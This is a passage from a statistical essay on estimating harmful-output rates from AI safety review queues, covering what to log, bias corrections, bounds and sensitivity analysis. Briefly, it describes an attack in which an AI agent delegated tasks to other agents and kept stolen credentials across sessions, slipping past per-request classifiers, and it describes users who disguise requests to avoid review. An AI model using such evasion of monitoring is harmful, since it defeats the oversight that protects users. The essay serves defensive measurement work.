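The log should keep the raw score as well as the flag. Suppose reviewers have time for only 5,000 of the month's 10,000 flagged conversations, so they prioritize high scores. They read all 4,000 conversations that scored above 0.9 and a random 1,000 of the 6,000 that scored between 0.8 and 0.9. They find harm in 92.5% of the first group and 5% of the second, for a total of 3,750 conversations, or 75% of those they read. An analyst who has only the flag would apply 75% to the whole queue and report 7,500 harmful conversations. With the score, the analyst can weight each group's rate by its share of the queue, which gives 0.4 × 92.5% + 0.6 × 5% = 40%, or 4,000 conversations.

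A score can be interpreted only if the classifier's version is known. After retraining, a score of 0.85 may correspond to a much higher harm rate than before. If reviewers also read more of the new version's flags to check its performance, an analyst who pools the versions will overestimate harm among conversations scored by the old version.

Logging the threshold in force at each time shows which scores had a chance of review. Suppose a company lowers its threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 in the middle of the month. Conversations scoring 0.75 have labels only from the second half, but a pooled analysis applies the harm rate from those labels to the first half too. If the company lowered the threshold in response to a wave of abuse, the estimate for the first half will be too high. The logged threshold reveals this gap in positivity, but the labels for the first half are still missing.

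### Other routes into the queue

A classifier is often only one source of flags. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known prohibited material. Users may report conversations as well.

User reports usually bias the estimate upward, because people tend to report output that looks harmful. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 9,900 unflagged conversations and find ten harmful ones, which puts *q* at about 0.1%. They also read 500 conversations that users reported but the classifier didn't flag, and find 200 harmful ones. If the log doesn't record which conversations came from user reports, the analyst counts 210 harmful conversations among 10,400 and estimates *q* at 2%, nearly 20 times too high.

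A keyword rule that matches "kill" may send reviewers many harmless questions from programmers about killing a computer process. If the conversations it flags are harmful less often than others with the same score, leaving the rule out of the log makes the estimated rate of harmful output too low.

The log should record every route that applied to a conversation, even if one was enough to send it to the review queue. It should also record the routes for conversations that no one reviewed, because the weights depend on all the traffic.

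### Priority, capacity and inclusion probability

A conversation queued for review may not be reviewed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that OpenAI's small review team cannot keep pace with the disturbing messages in ChatGPT.

Limited review capacity biases the estimate downward if harm is more common on busy days. Suppose reviewers read all 1,000 conversations flagged on Monday and find that 40% are harmful. On Tuesday a coordinated attack produces 4,000 flags, 70% of them harmful, and the same team reads a random 1,000. Of the conversations reviewed over the two days, 55% are harmful, but the rate among all flagged conversations is 64%. Logging the date and the backlog makes it possible to correct this, as long as reviewers choose at random within each day. If they work by priority, the log must also contain each conversation's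 priority.

Flagged cases that reviewers quickly dismiss need labels too. At OpenAI, trained staff may dismiss or deprioritize a flagged case as low risk. If a company labels only the cases that pass this first look, the labeled cases will be more harmful than the dismissed ones. Analysts can't fully correct for this using fields recorded before the dismissal, because the reviewer also relied on what they read in the case.

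When a company samples conversations at random, each conversation's inclusion probability summarizes everything the draw depended on. An analyst can estimate the rate correctly by weighting on this number alone, and the other fields only make the estimate more precise. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) requires these probabilities to be known by design and bounded away from zero. The company should store them at the time of the draw, as Pinterest does in its sampling records, because later changes to scores or thresholds may make them impossible to reconstruct. It should also record which of the drawn conversations reviewers actually read, because the real probabilities differ from the planned ones if reviewers skip languages they don't know.

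### Product, policy and the amount of text

Products differ in their users and their review rules. If a company reviews its consumer chat app more heavily than its programming interface, and harmful output is more common in the app, an estimate that doesn't account for the product will be too high.

The policy version matters because it determines what the label means. Suppose a company widens its policy in the middle of the month, which raises the harm rate in a band from 4% to 6%, and reviewers read twice as many conversations in the second half. If traffic is equal in both halves, the month's average rate is 5%, but pooling the reviewed conversations gives 5.3%. An analyst can separate the periods if the log records the policy version, but comparing them under a single policy requires relabeling some of the older conversations.

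The meaning of a score also depends on how much text the classifier processed. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on about 50 organizations in which one AI agent assigned tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A classifier that receives one request at a time may give each step of such an attack a low score.

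In a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations with the same low score, the classifier processed 90,000 in full, and 0.2% of these are harmful. The other 10,000 are long, and the classifier processed only the end of each. Of these, 5% are harmful. If reviewers read one in ten of the fully processed conversations but one in 100 of the long ones, the harm rate among reviewed conversations is 0.25%, compared with 0.68% overall.

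Reviewers may have more context than the classifier. At OpenAI, they consider the surrounding conversation and patterns of behavior over time. A reviewer may label a conversation harmful because of a passage that the classifier never received, so the log should record the context available to each.

### What not to condition on

It may seem safest to adjust for everything in the log, but some variables introduce bias. A causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, helps to identify them:

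```
past violations ─────→ harmful output
       │                     │
       ↓                     ↓
    review ────────────────→ ban ────→ appeal
```

Past violations are related to both review and harm, so the analyst should condition on them. A ban is an effect of both, because the company imposes it only after a reviewer confirms harm. Statisticians call such a common effect a collider, and conditioning on it creates a statistical association between its causes.

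In the account-history example, suppose that every conversation confirmed as harmful leads to a ban, that there are no other bans, and that each conversation comes from a different account. There are then 520 bans. An analyst who conditions on both account history and bans finds that all reviewed conversations followed by a ban were harmful and all other reviewed conversations were harmless. Because no unreviewed conversation led to a ban, the analyst treats them all as harmless and estimates 520 harmful conversations, or 0.52%, instead of 1.4%.

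Appeals carry some of the same information, so they should not be a variable in the adjustment. If half of the banned users appeal, conditioning on account history and appeals gives an estimate of 0.97%. If an appeal shows that a reviewer made a mistake, the company should correct the label.

Account history can cause the same error if an analyst looks it up too late. A violation confirmed in March is legitimate history for a conversation in April. But if the log stores only the account's current status, that status may reflect the review of the April conversation itself. The company should save the status as it stood when the conversation was flagged.

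Keeping only variables that precede review prevents most of these errors, but some earlier variables also cause bias. Curnow, Tilling and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple imputation of missing data under missing at random*, give the example of a child's birth weight in a study of body mass index (BMI) at age seven. Being a twin affects both birth weight and later BMI, and they assume that something unmeasured affects both birth weight and whether the child's BMI is recorded. Using birth weight to fill in missing BMIs can then bias the estimated relationship between BMI and the mother's education, unless the analyst also includes twin status. In their simulation, the bias grew roughly in proportion to the share of missing values, which is a concern for a log missing 99% of its labels.

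For a chatbot, the number of support tickets could play the role of birth weight. Users in distress may file more tickets and have more harmful conversations, while large customers may file more tickets and be reviewed more often. Ticket counts then share one cause with harm and another with review, although they affect neither. Among accounts with many tickets, those of smaller customers are more likely to involve distress and are reviewed less, so adjusting for tickets alone makes the estimate too low. Also adjusting for customer size removes this bias.

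*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) turns these ideas into a check that an analyst can make by looking at the diagram. Labels are missing at random if no arrow or unrecorded common cause directly connects review with harm, and review shares no unrecorded cause with any recorded variable. The check normally assumes that review does not affect any other variable of interest, which rules out bans and appeals as variables. The result is reliable only if the diagram is correct, and an analyst cannot confirm from the log alone that the diagram is complete.

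Variables that affect review but have no relation to harm, such as random assignment to one of two review offices when one has more staff, are best left out of the adjustment. *Multiple imputation using auxiliary imputation variables that only predict missingness* (Curnow, Cornish and colleagues, 2024) shows that including such a variable can amplify existing bias. In the paper's linear model, with equal effects and variances and nearly all values missing, the bias grows by half. The variable explains some of the variation in review that is unrelated to harm, so more of the remaining variation comes from the unrecorded cause of the bias. The office is still worth logging, because differences between reviewers can provide separate evidence about harm.

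### The doubly robust estimator

Once the log contains the right variables, the analyst has to use them in a model. The doubly robust estimator combines the conditional form's model of harm with the weighted form's model of review, and gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. With *m*(*X*) for the predicted harm rate and π̂(*X*) for the estimated chance of review, it is

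estimated rate = average of [ *m*(*X*) + *R* × (*Y* − *m*(*X*)) / π̂(*X*) ].

The estimator first predicts harm for every conversation. It then measures the prediction errors on the reviewed conversations and weights those errors to represent all traffic.

Suppose that the harm model in the account-history example ignores past violations and predicts 3.714% for everyone, while the review probabilities of one-half and 5% are correct. The predictions add up to 3,714 harmful conversations. Of the 10,000 reviewed conversations from accounts with past violations, 500 are harmful, but the model predicted 371. Dividing the difference of about 129 by one-half adds 257 to the total. Of the 4,000 reviewed conversations from other accounts, 20 are harmful, but the model predicted 149. Dividing this difference, also about 129, by 5% subtracts 2,571. The resulting estimate is 1,400, which is correct.

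If instead the harm model is right and the review model wrongly gives every conversation a 14% chance of review, the harm model's errors cancel within each group and the total is again 1,400. But if the log has no account history, neither model can use it. The predictions then fit the reviewed conversations on average, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 3,714.

The algebra explains all three results. If labels are missing at random given *X*, the estimator's error at a given *X* is

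(*m* − *h*) × (1 − π / π̂),

where *h* and π are the true harm rate and chance of review. The product is zero if either model is right. It can be large if the estimated chance of review is much too small. Suppose the true chance is one in 100 and the model puts it at one in 1,000. The second factor is then −9, so a harm model that is 0.1 percentage points too high produces an estimate that is 0.9 points too low.

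Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested what happens when both models are moderately wrong. They simulated data with half of the outcomes missing and gave the analyst transformed versions of the true variables. The resulting models looked trustworthy, and their predictions had correlations of about 0.9 with those of the correct models. But none of the doubly robust methods they tried did better than predicting the missing values by simple regression, and they concluded that "two wrong models are not better than one" in at least some settings.

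The method is more attractive when the company has selected conversations for review at random, because it then knows each conversation's probability of review. A language model can serve as the harm model by rating every conversation, while people label a sample. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a design of this kind. Even poor ratings from the language model would not bias the estimate in large samples, although better ratings would make it more precise.

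The human labels are still essential. In simulations with a true rate of about 43%, *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* found that estimates from machine labels alone were off by 6 to 14 percentage points. The number of human labels also limits accuracy. *Double Robust Semi-Supervised Inference for the Mean* (2021) studies data in which labeled cases are a shrinking share of the total. When the analyst has to estimate the chance of review, the error of that estimate depends on the number of labeled cases, which is 10,000 in the running example even though the log has a million entries.

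No version of this estimator can make up for variables that were not logged. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) applies one to selective labels, but assumes that selection depends only on observed data. *Rescuing double robustness* (2025) aims for safer estimates when both models are wrong, but still assumes that labels are missing at random. If only conversations above a hard threshold are reviewed, the estimator also cannot correct the harm model's predictions below it, because none of those conversations have labels.

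### Traffic that never enters the log

An estimate can describe only logged traffic. Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic generally keeps the results of its safety classifiers but not the inputs or outputs, so it may have a score for a conversation but no text for a reviewer to read. OpenAI lets zero-retention customers share content when they appeal a decision or help with an investigation. Labels from those cases would not be representative, since customers have more reason to appeal when they think a flag was wrong.

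Suppose the 1,000,000 logged conversations have a harm rate of 0.499%, and zero-retention customers produce another 250,000 conversations. The rate for all traffic is 0.42% if 0.1% of those additional conversations are harmful, and 0.80% if 2% are. Applying the logged rate to all traffic assumes that both groups of customers have the same harm rate, and there is little reason to expect this. Anthropic worked with banks, hospitals, law firms and other organizations, many of them in regulated industries, to develop its newer system for zero-retention customers. Reporting the volume of excluded traffic separately is safer. Accidental omissions, such as Anthropic's logging gap of 2025–26, also restrict the estimate to the conversations that were logged.

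Deletion can also remove part of the population after it has been logged. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that the company keeps the classification scores of flagged consumer chats for up to seven years, but removes chats that users delete from its storage within 30 days. If users are more likely to delete embarrassing or harmful exchanges, a later sample of the surviving chats will underestimate harm. A company can reduce this bias by counting the conversations in each recorded group before deletion, since the conditional estimate uses those totals as weights. Reviewers still need the text to label conversations, so the company must also draw any random sample for review before the text is deleted.

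### A minimal log record

The record below contains no conversation text, so a company could keep it longer than the conversation where its privacy commitments allow. The company needs a record for every conversation, including those that nobody reviewed.

| Field | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|
| Conversation identifier and time | Links the entries and separates periods with different harm rates or workloads |
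| Product and retention terms | Defines the population and shows whether review was possible |
| Raw score from each classifier | Separates conversations that a simple flag would group together |
| Classifier version | Shows which scores are comparable |
| Text the classifier processed | Distinguishes a low score for a whole conversation from a low score for a fragment |
| Threshold and flagging rules in force | Shows which conversations had no chance of review |
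| Every route into the queue, including "none" | Keeps user reports and keyword matches apart from random samples |
| Account history when the conversation was flagged | Corrects for extra attention to past violators without including later bans |
| Watch list, with the reason and date of entry | Shows which accounts had a greater chance of review |
| Queue priority and backlog | Explains why reviewers read some flagged conversations and not others |
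| Inclusion probability and result of the draw | Supplies the weights and identifies drawn conversations that nobody read |
| Review status, including quick dismissals | Shows which conversations a person opened and whether a label is missing |
| Reviewer or review office | Allows comparisons between reviewers, but does not belong in the adjustment if assignment was random |
| Label, policy version and text the reviewer read | Fixes what "harmful" means and which part of the conversation it refers to |
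| Later bans and appeals, in a separate table | Allows label corrections while keeping effects of review out of the adjustment |

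## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when flagging used unrecorded context

Even a careful log omits some of what people knew when they selected conversations for review. A reviewer may open a conversation because a colleague mentioned the account, or skip one because its first line looks harmless. If such information is also related to harm, it is unrecorded context. The labels are then missing not at random, and the conditional estimate has an error whose size can't be calculated from the log. But an analyst can often work out the direction of the error and calculate how much the estimate would change under any assumed difference in harm rates between reviewed and unreviewed conversations with the same recorded data.

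### Which way the estimate errs

Among conversations with the same recorded data, let π be the chance of review, *h*₁ the harm rate among reviewed conversations and *h*₀ the rate among unreviewed ones. The true rate is π*h*₁ + (1 − π)*h*₀, but the conditional estimate applies *h*₁ to all of them, so

error = (1 − π) × (*h*₁ − *h*₀).

The estimate is too high if unrecorded information led reviewers to choose worse conversations. In the score band from the account-history example, reviewers favored accounts with past violations. If the log no longer contained that history, the estimate for the band would be the rate among the reviewed conversations, which is 3.71% (520 of 14,000). The rate among the other 86,000 is 1.02%. The error is the unreviewed share times the difference between the two rates, or 0.86 × (3.71 − 1.02) = 2.3 percentage points, which matches the covariance formula.

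If harmful users avoid the cues that lead to review, the estimate is too low. Suppose that reviewers choose from another band of 100,000 conversations by glancing at one-line summaries, which the company doesn't store. In 10,000 of the conversations, users have worded their requests to sound routine. Of these, 10% are harmful, but reviewers open only one in 100. Of the other 90,000, 1% are harmful and reviewers open one in ten. Reviewers therefore read 9,100 conversations and find 100 harmful ones, a rate of 1.1%. The true rate is 1.9%. The estimate is lower because reviewers opened so few of the disguised conversations that they found only ten of the 1,000 harmful ones.

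Tips from users push the estimate up, and coded language pushes it down. Both effects can occur in the same queue, and an analyst who knows only that they exist can't tell which is larger.

The direction of the error is clearer for the two crude figures from the running example. As estimates of the overall rate of harmful output, the 40% precision is almost certainly too high and the 0.4% confirmed share too low. Health authorities had similar figures early in the COVID-19 pandemic because they tested few people, mostly those with symptoms. Irons and Raftery (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Infections from Deaths, Confirmed Cases, Tests, and Random Surveys*, note that the positive share of tests tends to greatly overestimate the infection rate, while confirmed cases largely underestimate the number of infections.

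### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski showed in 1989 how much one can learn about a population without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. In the running example, the harmful-output rate is 0.004 + 0.99*q*, where *q* is the harm rate among unflagged conversations. Because *q* must be between 0 and 1, the harmful-output rate is between 0.4% and 99.4%.

If the reviewers' labels are correct, this range is certain to contain the true rate, but it is almost useless because it is 99 percentage points wide. The width equals the share of conversations that nobody reviewed, so reviewing ten times as many would only narrow it to 90 points.

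*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) deals with a similarly small share of people tested. By April 6, 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, New York 1.7% and Italy 1.2%, so the worst-case ranges for the infection rate were at least 98 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari narrowed them by assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. They considered this highly credible because people generally needed symptoms or known contact with an infected person to get a test. Under this assumption, the infection rate was between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois, 0.8% and 64.5% in New York, and 0.3% and 51.0% in Italy. These ranges also allow for infections that the tests missed.

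The corresponding assumption for the review queue is that unflagged conversations are no more harmful than flagged ones. Stronger assumptions can use the score bands from the hard-threshold example, where 5% of the conversations scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 were harmful:

| Added assumption | Harmful-output rate | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% to 99.4% | 0.4% |
| Unflagged conversations are no more harmful than flagged ones | 0.4% to 40% | 1% |
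| Harm never becomes more common as the score falls | 0.4% to 5.35% | 7.5% |
| The harm rate at least halves from each score band to the next one down | 0.4% to 0.83% | 48% |

Hardly anyone would dispute the assumption in the second row, but an upper limit of 40% doesn't help a company decide anything. The third row is more informative because it caps *q* at the 5% found just above the threshold, but its assumption is less secure. Torabi and colleagues warn that harm rates often rise and fall across a classifier's range of scores. The fourth row gives a range narrow enough to use, but nothing in the log supports the halving rule. The long-tailed curve from the hard-threshold example violates this rule immediately below the threshold, where the harm rate falls only from 5% to 4%.

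None of these assumptions raises the lower bound, because each is consistent with the classifier having flagged every harmful conversation. To raise it, we need a reason to believe that some harmful conversations went unflagged.

### An odds ratio for unreviewed conversations

An assumption of this kind either holds or fails. A sensitivity parameter, by contrast, expresses how far the labels depart from missing at random. One convenient choice is the odds ratio of harm between unreviewed and reviewed conversations with the same recorded data:

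ψ = [*h*₀ / (1 − *h*₀)] / [*h*₁ / (1 − *h*₁)].

A value of 1 means that labels are missing at random. Below 1, the unreviewed conversations are less harmful than the reviewed ones, and above 1 they are more harmful. Once the analyst chooses ψ, the unknown rate follows:

*h*₀ = ψ*h*₁ / (1 − *h*₁ + ψ*h*₁).

In the account-history band with the history hidden, the odds of harm among reviewed conversations are 520 to 13,480, or 0.0386. If ψ is 4, the odds among unreviewed conversations are 0.154, which corresponds to a harm rate of 13.4%. The 86,000 unreviewed conversations would then contain about 11,500 harmful ones, and the whole band about 12,000. Other values of ψ give the following results:

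| ψ | Harm rate among unreviewed | Harmful conversations in the band | Rate for the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 520 | 0.5% |
| 1/4 | 0.96% | 1,341 | 1.3% |
| 0.27 (the true value) | 1.02% | 1,400 | 1.4% |
| 1/2 | 1.9% | 2,147 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 3,714 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 6,680 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 12,016 | 12.0% |
| No upper limit | 100% | 86,520 | 86.5% |

An analyst who allows ψ to be anywhere from 1/4 to 4 would report a range of about 1.3% to 12%, which barely includes the true rate of 1.4%. The conditional estimate is 3.7%, with a 95% sampling interval of about ±0.3 percentage points, so the whole interval is well above the true rate.

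With several groups, the analyst applies the range for ψ within each group and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of all conversations. A group with no reviewed conversations has no *h*₁, so it keeps its worst-case range of 0% to 100%. If reviewers see no conversations in a language that makes up 2% of traffic, that language alone widens the overall range by two percentage points.

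The odds ratio can also describe how people selected conversations. In the band, reviewers read 520 of the 1,400 harmful conversations and 13,480 of the 98,600 harmless ones. The odds of review were therefore 3.7 (1/0.27) times as high for harmful conversations as for harmless ones. Someone who knows the review team may find 3.7 easier to judge than 0.27.

*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) applies the selection version to COVID-19. If infected Italians were at least as likely as uninfected ones to get a test, at most 16.9% of the population had been infected by April 24, 2020. That upper bound falls to 9.4% if infected people's odds of getting a test were at least twice those of uninfected people, and to 5.1% if they were at least five times as high. Assuming that this odds ratio was at most ten raises the lower bound from 0.34% to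 3.25%.

When flagging uses a hard threshold, a range for ψ such as 1/4 to 4 is misleading. No conversation below the threshold has a reviewed counterpart with the same score, so the analyst can only compare all unflagged conversations with all flagged ones. ψ must then also reflect how well the classifier separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. With a precision of 40%, values from 1/4 to 4 give a total rate between 14.5% and 72%. A total rate of 0.5%, which is far more plausible, requires a ψ of about 1/670.

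### From one band to a full log

A real log has too many combinations of recorded data for a table of groups. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, provide a framework for such data. Their main assumption is that, for every combination *x* of recorded data, the analyst can set limits on the difference between the two rates:

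lower limit(*x*) ≤ *h*₀(*x*) − *h*₁(*x*) ≤ upper limit(*x*).

Here *h*₁(*x*) and *h*₀(*x*) are the rates of harmful output among reviewed and unreviewed conversations with recorded features *x*. The true rate at *x* equals *h*₁(*x*) plus the unreviewed share at *x* times the difference *h*₀(*x*) − *h*₁(*x*), so lower and upper limits on this difference give lower and upper bounds on the true rate. If both limits are zero, labels are missing at random given *x*. If the limits allow *h*₀(*x*) to take any value from 0 to 1, the bounds are the worst-case range.

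The simplest version assumes the unreviewed rate is between Γ_low and Γ_high times the reviewed rate. This ratio of rates, Γ, is close to the odds ratio when harm is rare. In the account-history band, a Γ between 1/4 and 4 gives 1.3% to 13.3%, while an odds ratio in the same range gives 1.3% to 12.0%. Their results differ more when harm is common. Four times a reviewed rate of 40% is 160%, which the analyst has to cap at 100%, while an odds ratio of 4 gives 73%.

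Many older methods assume a limit on how strongly a hidden factor influenced selection. Rambachan and colleagues assume limits on the outcomes instead, because analysts may find it hard to reason about the past choices of judges, doctors or managers, especially when several people shaped one decision. A review queue may be similarly hard to reason about when it depends on a classifier, a priority rule and a reviewer. They also show that common limits on selection imply limits on outcomes, so an analyst who understands the selection can still use the framework.

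To estimate the upper bound, the analyst needs the harm model *m*(*X*) and the review model π̂(*X*) from the doubly robust estimator. For the overall harm rate, the estimator of Rambachan and colleagues simplifies to

upper bound = average of [ *RY* + Γ_high × *V* ],

where *V* = (1 − *R*) × *m*(*X*) + *R* × (*Y* − *m*(*X*)) × (1 − π̂(*X*)) / π̂(*X*).

The first term counts confirmed harm. The average of *V* estimates harm among unreviewed conversations as if labels were missing at random, corrected using the prediction errors on reviewed conversations. Γ_high scales that estimate up for the upper bound, and substituting Γ_low gives the lower bound. In the account-history band, confirmed harm is 520 conversations, *V* sums to 3,194 and Γ_high is 4, so the upper bound is 520 + 4 × 3,194 ≈ 13,297 conversations.

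The analyst splits the log into parts and predicts each part with models fitted to the others, so a conversation's own label never affects its prediction. The error in the bounds depends on the product of the two models' errors, as in the doubly robust estimator, so the bounds can be accurate even when each model's error shrinks slowly as the data grows. The analyst can also calculate a confidence interval that covers sampling error at both ends of the range. The method requires a strict form of positivity, in which every conversation's chance of review exceeds some fixed minimum, so it can't be used with a queue that has a hard threshold.

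#### The bank application

The researchers applied the framework to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia from July 2017 to July 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Nobody knows how many of the rest would have defaulted. Applicants could also decline an offer, perhaps because they had a better one from another bank, and the data didn't record this.

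The analysis set Γ_low to 1 and varied Γ_high, which assumes that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded data. The choice of Γ_high affected individual predictions. If a lender funded only the third of applications with the lowest predicted risk, replacing a score trained on funded loans with one that sets Γ_high to 2 would reverse the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

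It also affected how accurate an existing credit score appeared to be. The score's error was 0.143 among funded loans, but could be from 0.138 to 0.182 among all applications if Γ was at most 2. (These figures are labeled mean square errors in the paper, but with so few defaults they are probably the square roots.) On a common measure of how well a score ranks people, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score's result was 0.637 if funding was unrelated to hidden risk. With Γ up to 1.5, it could be from 0.575 to 0.705.

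Among funded loans, the score's error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The error ranges for the two groups began to overlap when Γ reached 1.69. The finding that the score was less accurate for poorer applicants therefore holds as long as unfunded applicants were less than 1.69 times as likely to default as comparable funded ones.

An AI company would need to choose different limits for Γ. A bank tries to fund safe applicants, so those without outcomes are probably riskier than those it funded. A review queue selects dangerous conversations, which means the unlabeled ones are probably less harmful. A natural starting range for the queue is therefore Γ below 1, extended above 1 if users may be evading review. Even the bank's lower limit of 1 is debatable, because applicants who turned down its loan for a better offer may have been unusually safe.

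The analyst can also set the limits from data, for example by using a proxy, an imperfect substitute for the human label that is available for every conversation, reviewed or not. If a language model had rated every conversation, the analyst could assume that its ratings disagree with human labels equally often among reviewed and unreviewed conversations. Suppose the model disagrees with reviewers on 2% of reviewed conversations and rates 1% of unreviewed ones harmful. The harm rate among unreviewed conversations is then between 1% and 3%. The assumption could easily fail if users who evade review also evade detection by the language model. Differences between randomly assigned reviewers can also supply limits.

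### When the overall rate is already known

Medical researchers sometimes know the overall rate of a disease from another source, and can use it to limit the effect of hidden factors. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) builds such knowledge into a model of who gets tested. Each patient has a risk score that combines recorded features with a hidden term, such as how ill the patient looks to the doctor. The chances of having the disease and of being tested both depend on this score. The researchers point out that without further constraints, the untested patients could all have the disease or all be free of it.

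The first constraint fixes the overall disease rate at its known value. Under the second, at least one recorded feature affects testing only through risk. For example, a doctor who already knows a patient's risk of cancer might not consider the patient's height when deciding whether to test. On 200 simulated datasets, each constraint generally made the model's estimates more precise and more accurate.

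They then studied 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51% had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. They set the overall rate at 2%, using published statistics. This constrains the model because the rate among untested women, *h*₀, must be about 1% to satisfy 0.51 × 3% + 0.49 × *h*₀ = 2%.

Without the known overall rate, the model inferred that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, contrary to earlier medical research. Women under 50 rarely get mammograms in Britain, so the youngest women tested had unusually high risk, and the model wrongly applied their rates to untested women of the same age. Fixing the overall rate produced a more plausible trend. The inferred risks also had some predictive value for untested women. Among those who returned for a later visit, 4.1% of the highest-risk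 fifth had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1.6% of the lowest-risk fifth. This supports the model's ranking of patients but doesn't test the overall rate, which the researchers supplied.

In the running example, the same arithmetic would give a *q* of 0.1% if the company knew that 0.5% of all conversations were harmful, but that overall rate is what the company wants to find out. Public health researchers have measured the rates of many diseases, and a rate from one study can be useful in another because the disease is the same. In April 2020, for example, Indiana tested a random sample of its residents for the coronavirus. *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020) uses that survey to help correct the state's case counts, although only 3,658 of the 15,495 people contacted were in the final sample. Irons and Raftery similarly anchored their estimates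 for the whole United States to random surveys in Indiana and Ohio.

A harmful-output rate depends on one company's policy, model and users, and can change with the next release, so a competitor's figure or last year's figure is weak evidence. A missed harmful conversation may never lead to anything the company records, whereas a missed cancer usually comes to light when the patient falls ill. The company could estimate the overall rate by labeling a random sample, but then it would no longer need the constraint for that purpose. The constraint could still help it estimate how risk varies between groups too small for the sample to cover well.

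The second constraint is also harder to justify for a review queue. For example, reviewers with a daily quota may avoid long conversations however dangerous they look, so conversation length could affect review in ways unrelated to risk.

### Where a range can come from

A company without a known rate has to defend its range for ψ in other ways. Knowing which way hidden information steered reviewers helps most when the conditional estimate is probably too high. If the company can show that this information only ever steered them toward worse cases, ψ can't exceed 1, and the range for the account-history band shrinks from 1.3%–12% to 1.3%–3.7%. Evidence that users evade review would undermine this argument.

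Partial records can narrow the range further. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations in a band and find 300 harmful ones. The log doesn't show which conversations users reported, but the support team knows that users reported exactly 100 of the reviewed conversations and none of the others in the band. If reviewers chose the remaining 9,900 without regard to harm, those contain between 200 and 300 harmful conversations, depending on how many of the reported ones were harmful. The rate for the band is therefore between 2.1% and 3.0%, apart from sampling error. Without that count, allowing ψ to range from 1/4 to 4 would have given 1.0% to 10.2%.

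Analysts can also compare hidden factors with recorded ones. Suppose a second product uses the same review team but logs account history. The analyst can estimate harm among its unreviewed conversations with the history included, then calculate what ψ would have been without it. If the second product resembles the account-history band, ψ would be 0.27. An analyst who believes that nothing missing from the first product's log matters more than account history would then use a range of 0.27 to 3.7.

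*Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) makes this comparison part of the model. Its parameter limits the ratio of unmeasured to measured confounding, where confounding means distortion caused by factors related to both selection and outcome. A value of 1 means that hidden factors distort the result no more than the chosen recorded ones do. The paper describes the choice of recorded factors as critical and leaves it to the researcher. Caution is warranted for a review queue because companies tend to log what is easy to store, such as language and account age, while a reviewer's first impression of the text may be a much stronger sign of harm than either.

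### The value at which a conclusion reverses

An analyst can also start from a conclusion and find the value of ψ at which it stops being true, often called the breakdown value. Suppose the company wants to say that more than 1% of the conversations in the account-history band are harmful. With the history hidden, this holds unless ψ is below about 1/7. The claim that less than 5% are harmful fails if ψ exceeds 1.4. Both claims are true, but the first would hold even with a strong hidden factor, whereas a modest one working in the wrong direction would be enough to overturn the second.

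Comparing two models also requires deciding whether the hidden factor could affect them differently. Suppose reviewers read 14% of the conversations with each model and find harm in 2% of those they read from the old model and 3% from the new one. If the hidden factor could raise the unreviewed rate for one model and lower it for the other, the ranges for the two models' overall harm rates overlap once unreviewed rates can differ from reviewed ones by a factor of 1.27. If unreviewed rates differ from reviewed ones by the same factor for both models, the new model's overall harm rate is 1.5 times the old model's, whatever that factor is.

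The second assumption is reasonable if the users, classifier and reviewers stayed the same. The assumption is doubtful if the company trained the classifier on the old model's output, because the classifier may then miss new styles of harmful answer. A company that publishes a breakdown value for a comparison should say which assumption it used. The bank study's breakdown value of 1.69 is the more cautious kind because its calculation lets the hidden factor differ between income groups.

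For a single rate, a useful report would give the conditional estimate, the range with the reason for its limits, and the breakdown value for any claim that matters to a decision. For the account-history band, it could give a rate of 3.7% if reviewed and unreviewed conversations with the same recorded data are equally likely to be harmful, and a range of 1.3% to 12% if their odds of harm differ by a factor of up to four. It should also give the worst-case range of 0.5% to 86.5%, to show how much the assumptions narrow the range.

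### The objection that the range decides the answer

One criticism of these methods is that the data can't determine whether the range should end at 4 rather than 3 or 10. In the account-history band, for example, a narrower range of 1/3 to 3 gives bounds of 1.6% and 9.4%, which exclude the true rate. Manski and Molinari object to the usual form of sensitivity analysis, which calculates several estimates under different strong assumptions, because in many applications none of those assumptions is realistic.

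Stoye found that even a cautious-looking range of assumed values can largely determine the result in advance. Manski and Molinari had assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative COVID-19 tests were wrong, so their upper bound on the infection rate could never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. When Stoye instead assumed that tests detected between 70% and 95% of infections, the upper bound for Illinois on March 16, 2020 fell from 46% to 13%.

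Analysts can check their own ranges the same way, by working out what those ranges would imply for extreme data. The odds ratio has the opposite fault, because if reviewers find no harm in a group, *h*₁ is zero, and so *h*₀ is zero for every finite ψ. But with 50 reviewed conversations in the group, the true reviewed rate could still be almost 6%. Analysts should therefore apply ψ to the upper end of the sampling interval as well as to the observed rate.

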